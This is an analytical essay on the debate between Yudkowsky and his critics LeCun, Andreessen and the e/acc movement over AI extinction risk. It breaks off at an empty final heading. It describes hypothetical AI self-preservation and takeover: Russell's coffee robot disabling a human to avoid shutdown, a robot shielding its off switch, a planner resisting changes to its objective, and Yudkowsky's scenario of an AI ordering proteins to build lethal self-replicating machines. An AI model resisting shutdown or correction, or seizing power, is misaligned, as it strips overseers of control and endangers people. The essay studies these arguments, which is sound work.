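# LeCun, Andreessen and the e/acc movement against Yudkowsky's case for AI doom

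## What Yudkowsky argues and who answered him

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. He argues that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans, using anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. From 2023 to 2025 he took this argument from specialist forums to a general audience, and several prominent people in the technology industry publicly rejected it. They include the AI scientist Yann LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the "effective accelerationists" (e/acc), who want to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon co-founded the e/acc movement in 2022. These critics often disparage Yudkowsky and those who share his fear as "doomers". They disagree about where his argument fails, so understanding their answers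 requires separating the argument into its premises.

The fullest technical statement of Yudkowsky's case is MIRI's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which he wrote in 2022 as about forty numbered points on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He followed it with a short article in TIME magazine in March 2023. In September 2025, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then everyone dies. The hostile *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's statement of this thesis in full and criticizes the book for never arguing for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), though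 also critics, call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, AI "vastly better" than humans. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and Yudkowsky asks for surprisingly little of it. In the 2022 list he says he would accept a powerful AI that did some great and useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem can be solved, but that people don't yet have the knowledge to do it. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

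### The premises

Yudkowsky does not set the case out as a proof, but five premises carry it:

1. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers want.
3. Almost any final goal gives an agent reason to seek survival, resources and power. This is instrumental convergence.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
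5. After the first failure with such a system, nobody gets a second attempt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. In *Orthogonality*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a person who can feed a family only by selling tiny titanium cubes. That person will work out how to make a great many cubes and won't stop just because cubes are dull. Yudkowsky and Soares then ask the reader to imagine a machine whose actions follow directly from the same calculations, with no family to feed. The machine could pass an ethics exam and still go on making cubes.

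The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of moving from it to a much stronger claim, that intelligence and motives will in practice have almost nothing to do with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this mistake in their supplement, where they write that orthogonality implies nothing about how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. The thesis is a reason not to count on a clever enough machine seeing that killing people is wrong, but it adds little else to Yudkowsky's case, which depends mainly on his claim about training.

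Programmers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until an AI's outputs score well. They do not write in the AI's goals, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky's favorite evidence that this goes wrong is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only by how well they spread their genes, yet humans invented contraception. He calls this the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. One case is weak support for a forecast about a different process. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the numbers, gives the trainer more control than natural selection had, and answers that the skeptics' own examples do not involve general intelligence.

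Yudkowsky also has a more abstract argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce bad predictions, but a wrong goal may produce no errors if it leads to the same behavior as the right one in the situations that come up in training. The difference appears later, when the system is more capable and has new options. Developers can't let a lethal system act and then penalize it for killing them, so they have to train at a safe level and hope the lesson carries over. The book's fourth chapter is titled *You Don't Get What You Train For*.

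Instrumental convergence is the reason an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. Someone who does not know whether a superintelligence wants paperclips or diamonds can still guess that it will seek more matter, energy and computing power, as *Instrumental convergence* explains. That would give it reason to act against humans, who use resources and might switch it off. Yudkowsky puts the second point as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and he reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without actively seeking it. AI researchers were disputing this premise well before the current quarrel. TurnTrout's *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* covers an argument among well-known experts in September 2019. Whether the premise holds depends largely on how strongly, and over how long a period, an AI pursues its goals,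 because a system that only ever cared about its next answer would have little use for power.

Yudkowsky describes one way an AI could defeat humanity, which he offers as a lower bound on what it could do. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds self-replicating machines, which spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. His general point does not depend on nanotechnology. He argues that people cannot foresee the moves of something much better at finding moves than they are. In TIME, he compared this to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program stronger than any human. A mostly critical reviewer for The Argument still thinks the case is strongest on this point, provided the AI really can do anything any human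 has done, makes long-term plans and has no particular preference for human happiness.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the lethality to the last premise. Engineers usually learn by failing, but he argues that with a superintelligence, the failure that would teach them most also kills them. In *Irretrievability* (2026), he returned to this point with the example of the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test on Earth and knew the relevant physics. The best guess afterward was that fuel vapors had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions no ground test had reproduced. NASA lost $813 million, but it could try again.

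### Which premises need a hard takeoff

A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last depends partly on how fast AI improves. In a hard takeoff, AI would go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in days, weeks or at most months.

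Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this is fairly likely. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement, they compare intelligence with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium to a pile can raise the number of new neutrons per neutron from just under one to just over one. The physics is the same, but the reaction now runs away instead of dying out. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. AI that builds better AI could cross a similar threshold.

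But the two authors insist that speed affects only the urgency, not the outcome. Their argument requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass people at predicting and steering the world. This seems right for orthogonality, the failure of training and instrumental convergence, since those premises describe what a system is like, however long it took to build. The claim that a superintelligence would win does not strictly need a hard takeoff either, though a slow arrival would leave time to prepare defenses, possibly with other AIs as guards. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI list that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

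The speed of AI progress matters most to the claim that there is no second attempt. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier argues that if progress is continuous "we'll have more than one shot at the goal", and regards a runaway intelligence explosion as a key part of MIRI's story. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes both points. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky answers this sort of objection with the example of the fall of France in 1940. German battalions came through the Ardennes one after another, in a perfectly continuous process, but France had no time to study the first, work out what had changed and rebuild its fortifications before the next arrived.

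The analogy shows that gradual change can end in a single irreversible defeat. It doesn't show how much developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on their learning too little. One of his reasons for expecting this is that a sharp gain in capability would expose many alignment problems at about the same time. That argument requires a fast jump, though perhaps not one that takes only days. A slow takeoff would therefore remove some of the support for his confidence in extinction, though extinction would still be possible.

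### The TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME on March 29, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training.

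People remember the passage on enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Two days later he clarified that he was proposing a strike on the datacenter even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike on anyone. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

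In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky accuses some accelerationists of inventing quotations in which he calls for "bombing" or "nuking" datacenters. He is plainly right about "nuking". His complaint about "bombing" is narrower, because an airstrike is a bombing in ordinary speech, but the word alone omits that he meant states enforcing a treaty, not a private attacker with a truck. His policy has changed little. He now wants all specialized AI chips kept in a limited number of datacenters under international supervision, with conventional force as the last resort.

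### The critics

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. Throughout the clashes of 2023 to 2025 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, where he had founded the research lab Facebook AI Research. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky had written that the lab's leaders "vocally disdain" talk of safety, and had used the lab as his stock example of who would destroy the world if more careful developers held back. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds the kind of AI he recommends, so he now has a commercial stake in it.

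Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which he still helps run. The firm invests heavily in AI startups, and strict limits on AI would reduce their value. He also sat on the board of Meta, LeCun's employer, during these disputes.

Until late 2023, Guillaume Verdon wrote about e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google before he founded Extropic, a startup that designs chips for AI. He led Extropic in 2023 and still does, and a treaty that restricted AI chips would restrict his market. Yudkowsky also has a stake in the debate, since his institute depends on donors who take his warning seriously.

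### Chronology

- **March 2023:** The pause letter appears, and Yudkowsky answers it in TIME.
- **April 2023:** Yudkowsky and LeCun argue on Twitter.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of scientists sign a one-sentence statement that treats extinction from AI as a global priority.
- **June 2023:** Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World". Later that month LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debate Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto.
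- **October 2023:** Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- **December 2023:** Forbes reveals that Verdon is Beff Jezos.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill that LeCun and Andreessen's firm had both opposed.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book.

Orthogonality is nobody's main target. LeCun even relies on a version of it when he says that intelligence brings no wish to dominate.

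| Critic | Premises under attack |
|---|---|
| LeCun | Training fails to install the intended goals; most goals lead to power-seeking; there is no second attempt |
| Andreessen | Most goals lead to power-seeking (he denies that AI would have goals of its own) |
| Verdon and e/acc | A superintelligence would win; there is no second attempt. Some in the movement also dispute a value judgment outside the five premises, that the replacement of humans by AI would be a loss |

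## Why LeCun thinks advanced AI can be built safely

LeCun believes machines will one day be smarter than people. At a press event in Paris, he said there was "no question" about it, though he expected it to take many years (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what kind of machine a superintelligence would be and how gradually people would develop it.

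### The April 2023 exchange

LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter a few weeks after Yudkowsky's TIME article. LeCun compared AI with corporations, which can do things no individual can but are still subject to the law. He had made the same comparison in 2019, when he described companies and governments as superhuman entities whose objectives people already know how to correct. He thought AI would be easier to correct than a company, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objectives directly, while a law can only change a company's incentives.

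Yudkowsky denied that a corporation is superhuman in the relevant way. "Humans really scale very poorly," he wrote, and he doubted that all of Meta's employees put together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension of brilliance. He granted that employees with spears could certainly overrun one man with a spear, but noted that Garry Kasparov beat a large team of people from around the world at chess.

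Chess favors Yudkowsky's argument because a team gets only one move per turn, however many members it has. Most economic work is more like the spears example, and a car company builds cars vastly faster than any one person could. But spotting a loophole that no lawyer has noticed is closer to chess, and an AI would need that ability to get around the law. The history of corporations also gives LeCun's argument little support. The East India Company raised armies and took over a large part of the world. LeCun himself said in 2019 that the control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and he called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. If he is right, it is odd to cite that control as a reason to be confident about controlling something more capable.

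The two also argued about the effects of talking about doom. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaring people, including teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun held a senior job at Facebook and that Facebook had contributed to many cases of teenage depression, though he added that this would not excuse his own conduct. LeCun has since repeated the charge, and it has some support. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes members of an online group opposed to AI development who describe months of grief and trouble eating and sleeping. But a frightening forecast can still be correct, and LeCun agrees that fear is no reason to dismiss a risk.

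The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who preserved the exchange, called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense" and accused him of bad faith. Mowshowitz is partisan, since he shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, and the charge of bad faith looks wrong because LeCun had said much the same thing seven years earlier. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes him arguing that a robot takeover would take a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

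### Would an AI want power?

LeCun thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He argues that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, as wolves and chimpanzees did. Orangutans are almost as clever as humans but mostly solitary, and he says they have no such drive. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he adds that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent. On this view, a machine would want to take over only if somebody designed it to.

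Orangutans are a weak example, since males fight each other and sometimes die. But even a peaceful ape would show only that a mind can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, which Yudkowsky already accepts. He worries about instrumental convergence, which doesn't require that desire.

In September 2019, LeCun posted on Facebook an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with a toy problem. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot earns 1 − *p* on average if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button.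 Its best policy is to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody has given it any hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. He is right about the toy problem. If the designers add a penalty *c* for switching off the human, pressing the button earns 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the human alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. But the penalty covers only the one bad action the designers thought of. Zador remarked that a sufficiently powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its own off switch. That would hurt nobody and so incur no penalty, but Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. Muehlhauser quotes Russell's more general point that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimizer will often push the others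 to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

LeCun had further lines of defense:

- The robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee.
- People can add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behavior appears.
- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to destroy the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

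The first argument works for errands that end, but not for a standing order to keep the office supplied with coffee. LeCun had tagged the last argument as not really serious in a 2016 post, but by 2019 he was listing it with the others. It assumes that somebody already has a powerful machine that reliably does what it was built to do, which is the point in dispute.

LeCun gave his best evidence for the claim that developers can add new terms to an AI's objective later. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had then stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, after problems came to light. This shows that a company can correct a bad objective, but Facebook had first deployed it to an enormous number of people. A news feed also does not understand that its owners are about to change it, and it does not try to stop them.

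LeCun agreed with Russell that designing good objectives is hard, but maintained that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and mediated in the thread, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. That may explain part of the dispute, but the two sides also disagreed about whether such accidents are natural or far-fetched.

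### How much warning people would get

LeCun called the hard-takeoff scenario "utterly impossible". In a 2024 podcast, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that superintelligence would arrive gradually, not as an event. Researchers would first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then improve them and learn how to add guardrails along the way. Many groups would be doing this at once, and if one system went rogue, the well-behaved ones could police it. He doubted that any group could get far ahead, because ideas spread quickly. Other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months.

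LeCun also expects people to hold back if advanced AI proves unsafe. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said in Paris. In the worst case, he thinks, people would fail to find a way to make these systems safe and would not deploy them. In April 2023 he wrote that until someone had a semi-credible design for such a system, the whole discussion was about "the sex of angels", an idiom for a pointless debate.

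The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought some of LeCun's critics had misread LeCun as saying that there was no threat, when his position was closer to "we will see the threat and stop". Christiano was somewhat sympathetic to LeCun's doubts about a very sudden takeoff. But he thought "utterly impossible" was too strong, and he gave a takeoff lasting months a probability above 10%, depending on the definition. He thought the real questions were how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop building AI that it could not make safe.

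LeCun's plan works only if the danger is visible before deployment and every capable developer holds back. He says little about either condition. The second is harder to meet because, as he himself observes, ideas spread quickly. If competitors can reproduce a breakthrough in three months, one careful laboratory that stops may delay the dangerous system by only about that long.

### Jet engines

LeCun's favorite analogy is the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, since it did not exist yet. Engineers then refined the design for decades without a general theory of turbojet safety, and two-engine airliners now fly halfway around the world. LeCun says engine makers have no separate safety group, because a better engine is also a more reliable one. He expects AI to become safe in the same way. In the TIME interview, he says "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world"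 imagine engineers building the first transatlantic jet and loading it with a thousand passengers without testing it.

The magazine's editors added a note that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Those deaths are consistent with LeCun's point, since people learned from each crash. But the analogy works only if AI failures stay small enough to learn from, and Yudkowsky's premise that there will be only one attempt rules this out. Failures are more likely to stay small if progress is gradual, so LeCun's engineering argument depends on his argument that there will be warning.

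### Objective-driven AI

LeCun has a design in mind, which he calls objective-driven AI. Today's chatbots choose their next word from a learned probability distribution. His system would instead choose actions by predicting their consequences. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the parts, which would work roughly like this:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
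2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow. It ignores irrelevant detail, such as the exact position of leaves beside a road.
4. A cost module gives the predicted states a score for "discomfort", where lower is better.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to reduce the total cost, carries out the first action and begins again.

In symbols, the system looks for actions that minimize *C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₜ), where each *s* is a predicted state and *C* is its cost. The cost module has a hard-wired part, the intrinsic cost, and a part called the critic, which learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. Another module configures all of this for the task at hand. The scheme is still incomplete. A complex task such as traveling from New York to Paris requires plans at many levels, from catching a plane down to getting out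 of a chair, and LeCun told Fridman that nobody knows how to train a system to find those levels itself.

The guardrails are further terms in the cost function. LeCun's examples are that the system must obey humans, and that it must not obey them if this would hurt other humans. He told TIME that such a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails. This is too strong, because if a guardrail is one term in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If it is an absolute bar, the system rejects only plans it predicts will cross it, so a bad plan can still get through when the prediction is wrong or the designers drew the bar in the wrong place. LeCun thinks writing guardrails is manageable because it resembles writing laws for people. In his later interview with Fridman he was more careful, saying that there would be no silver bullet and no mathematical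 proof of safety, only repeated correction.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work, makes the most detailed objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He takes the design seriously but objects that LeCun's 2022 paper covers the content of the intrinsic cost in a few sentence fragments. The suggested terms include hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine designed to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it, and one designed to be curious has a reason to stop people from cutting off its access to new experiences.

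Other terms, such as pleasure at human joy and praise, are meant to make the machine kind. The paper does not explain how to build these, so Byrnes guesses that people might rate video frames from 1 to 10 for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would then train a neural network on the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it continually, which the network might well give the top score.

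The example illustrates a general problem with searching for the plan with the lowest score, though nobody expects that exact outcome. The network has learned from ordinary scenes, so its scores for very unusual ones may be badly wrong, and so may the critic's forecasts. A powerful planner searches a huge range of possible actions, and this search favors actions whose scores are mistakenly low because the planner can't distinguish them from good ones.

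Byrnes acknowledges that he may have guessed wrong about what LeCun intends. He also thinks a solution is possible in principle, because human brains do produce some kindness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might answer Byrnes's concerns. But it only proposes a fix to the cost terms, and LeCun's promise of safety depends on those terms working. LeCun usually answers that engineers will correct a faulty guardrail when they see it fail. That answer is in tension with his own paper, which says the intrinsic cost must be immutable so that the system does not drift toward bad behavior. Developers could still change the cost between versions, but a capable planner that foresaw the change would have a reason to prevent it, because the new version would no longer minimize the old cost.

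### Why he thinks LLMs are a dead end

LeCun agrees with his opponents about current systems, telling Fridman that "LLMs are not controllable." His case for safety therefore depends heavily on his forecast that LLMs cannot reach superintelligence. If they can, the guardrails of objective-driven AI will not protect anyone, because the dangerous system will not have them.

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is that their errors accumulate. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making the answer unacceptable, and that these errors are independent and permanent. An answer of *n* tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

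The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are weak. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". Many tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, are almost determined by the ones before them, while a few determine whether the answer is right. If a 1,000-token answer has only ten of these decisive tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, it is right about 90% of the time.

The worse assumption is that errors are permanent. A model can correct a mistake later in the same answer. Suppose that at each token, a model has a 1% chance of going wrong if it is on the right track and a 10% chance of recovering if it is on the wrong one. As the answer gets longer, the model's chance of being on the right track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. The formula describes a model that never corrects its mistakes, so it does not establish a limit on LLMs in general. LLMs now routinely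 produce correct answers far longer than it would allow.

LeCun also objected that an LLM uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, whether the question is easy or impossible. But as he acknowledged, the total grows with the number of tokens, so a model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing out more steps before it answers.

LeCun also argues that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and that text is an inadequate substitute. He estimated that an LLM trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much. The visual figure assumes that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, but another estimate is about a tenth of that. More importantly, much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. The comparison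 is a fair reason to want AI that learns from video, but it does not show that a system trained on text cannot become dangerous.

### The Munk Debate and his position in 2026

At the Munk Debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", while Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterward. That shift made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the debate's rules, although most of the audience still supported the motion.

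LeCun and Mitchell, who won the debate, had different reasons for rejecting the threat. Mitchell thought AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and she expected LeCun's own research program to fail too. LeCun thought human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away, by some route other than LLMs, but he expected researchers to deal with the threat. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that researchers would deal with it. LeCun's position was closer to theirs than the debate format suggested, since both treat safety as work that someone still has to do.

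That October he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to capture their regulators, as Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported. His tone has hardened since 2016, when he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline refer to that year's incidents of AI agents going rogue, which he blames on poor design and oversight. He is the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who is not deeply worried about the risks of AI.

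## Why Andreessen and the e/acc movement reject the doom case

LeCun thinks a badly designed AI could be dangerous and trusts engineers to design it well, whereas Marc Andreessen doesn't think that danger exists. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen promised every child an infinitely patient AI tutor and predicted that AI advisers would make wars less deadly. He rejected the fear of extinction on three grounds: AI is code and so wants nothing, nobody can test the claim that it will kill us, and the people who spread the fear are either zealots or profiteers.

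### Code that wants nothing

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", meaning that it is wrong about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that animals have motives because billions of years of evolution primed them to fight for survival, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. He writes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

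A chess program isn't alive either. It lists its legal moves and the opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. If one move wins a bishop (+3) when the opponent blunders but loses the queen (−9) otherwise, and another leads to +1 or 0, the program picks the second. If someone attacks its queen, it moves or defends the queen without feeling anything. Its opponent does well to assume that it "wants" to win. Yudkowsky's case only requires an AI to want things in this sense, so the absence of life or feeling doesn't refute his case.

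Andreessen could reply that a chess program never tries to stop its owner from closing the laptop, but that is only because its model of the world includes only the board. If a program chose its actions in the same way and its model included its own off switch, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from using the switch, like Russell's coffee robot. We need experiments to find out whether training produces such systems, because a definition of life can't settle that question.

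The essay also describes AI in ways that fit badly with its comparison of AI to a toaster. Andreessen expects AI assistants to be "infinitely compassionate" and thinks AI will probably become the control layer for everything in the world. In his annotations on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen may mean only that AI will behave compassionately, but if a lifeless machine can do that, it can also behave dangerously.

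The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attacked the claim about control a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He thought it obviously false that people completely control any system they build, and said a hacker like Andreessen should know that. The Chernobyl reactor melted down although its builders didn't want it to. This shows that building a system doesn't guarantee control of it, but a reactor doesn't resist repair, as the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario must. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, also criticized Andreessen, suggesting that his "not alive" sentence deserved a prize for packing in so many questionable assumptions.

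Andreessen and Ellis (2025) still present AI as best understood as code in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. By April 2026, Andreessen had added a different argument, that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon because a world of eight billion people is messy and slow to adapt (a16z, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, 2026). This argument is about the speed of change, and it could be right even if machines do have goals.

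### The demand for a test

Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know AI was entering a danger zone. He says believers mostly answer that he can't prove doom won't happen.

The question about the danger zone is a good one, and it is awkward for Yudkowsky because he holds that the first failure with a superintelligence is final. The only conclusive test of his forecast would therefore kill the people who ran it. But when people can't test a forecast directly, they often have to judge it by testing its parts. Nobody has fought a full nuclear war, for example, but physicists can study blast, fallout and smoke separately. Researchers can likewise test weaker AI systems to see whether training instils the intended goals and whether a capable AI resists shutdown. It is much harder to check whether the results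 would hold for a superintelligence, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu later developed the complaint about testability at length.

Andreessen's own position is no easier to test than the doom case. He never says what he would accept as evidence that a machine had acquired goals, and nobody can test in advance his claim that AI will save the world.

### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen's remaining argument is an analogy with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because it shut down their legal competitors. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source software. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win because they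 are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to stop banks from being "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger. Fortune (2023) said experts would probably quibble with the details, but it agreed that the same giants still dominated Wall Street. It added that the banking crisis of 2023 had exposed weaknesses elsewhere in banking. Size is also only part of the test of the law, since a bank can grow and still hold more capital against losses.

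This is a reasonable warning about lobbying, because a company invites suspicion when it warns that its product might kill everyone and then helps write the rules on who may build it. In October 2023, LeCun made a similar accusation against Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling the technology.

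But people's motives don't settle whether their claims about superintelligence are true. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Andreessen partly admits this. He writes that questioning people's motives isn't enough, promises to consider the arguments on their merits, and allows that the Baptists may sometimes be right. Then, after a few paragraphs on extinction, he returns to motives. He says that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", that some AI developers confess guilt to advertise how important their work is, and that the movement has become an apocalypse cult.

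The charge applies to investors too. Jacobs notes that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and stood to lose from limits on open-source AI. Yudkowsky does not fit the Bootlegger label well, because although a worldwide halt might protect the models that companies already sell, it would also stop them from training better ones, which is most of what their investors are paying for.

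### The price of delay

Andreessen does accept one danger, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He answers that nearly all of those things are already crimes and that governments and companies can use AI for defense. He wants big companies, startups and open-source developers to build as fast as they can, and he thinks the greatest risk is that China gets ahead. He says a ban would require a totalitarian world government, because AI is made from math and code, which anyone can get.

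In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen argued that any slowdown of AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Gizmodo, which found the manifesto ridiculous, described it as part of effective accelerationism. Andreessen listed Beff Jezos, Verdon's pseudonym, among his "patron saints".

Delaying AI could lose lives that it would have saved, and a rough calculation shows when that loss would outweigh the benefit. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even on the very generous assumption that AI would have saved all of them, and counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). For a 20-year halt, the threshold is about 15 points. The manifesto's complaint about delay is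 therefore serious for someone who puts the risk at a few percent and is asked to support the indefinite halt that Yudkowsky wants, but it has little force for someone who agrees with him about the risk. The complaint depends on extinction being unlikely, and the manifesto gives no reason to believe that it is.

### The will of the universe

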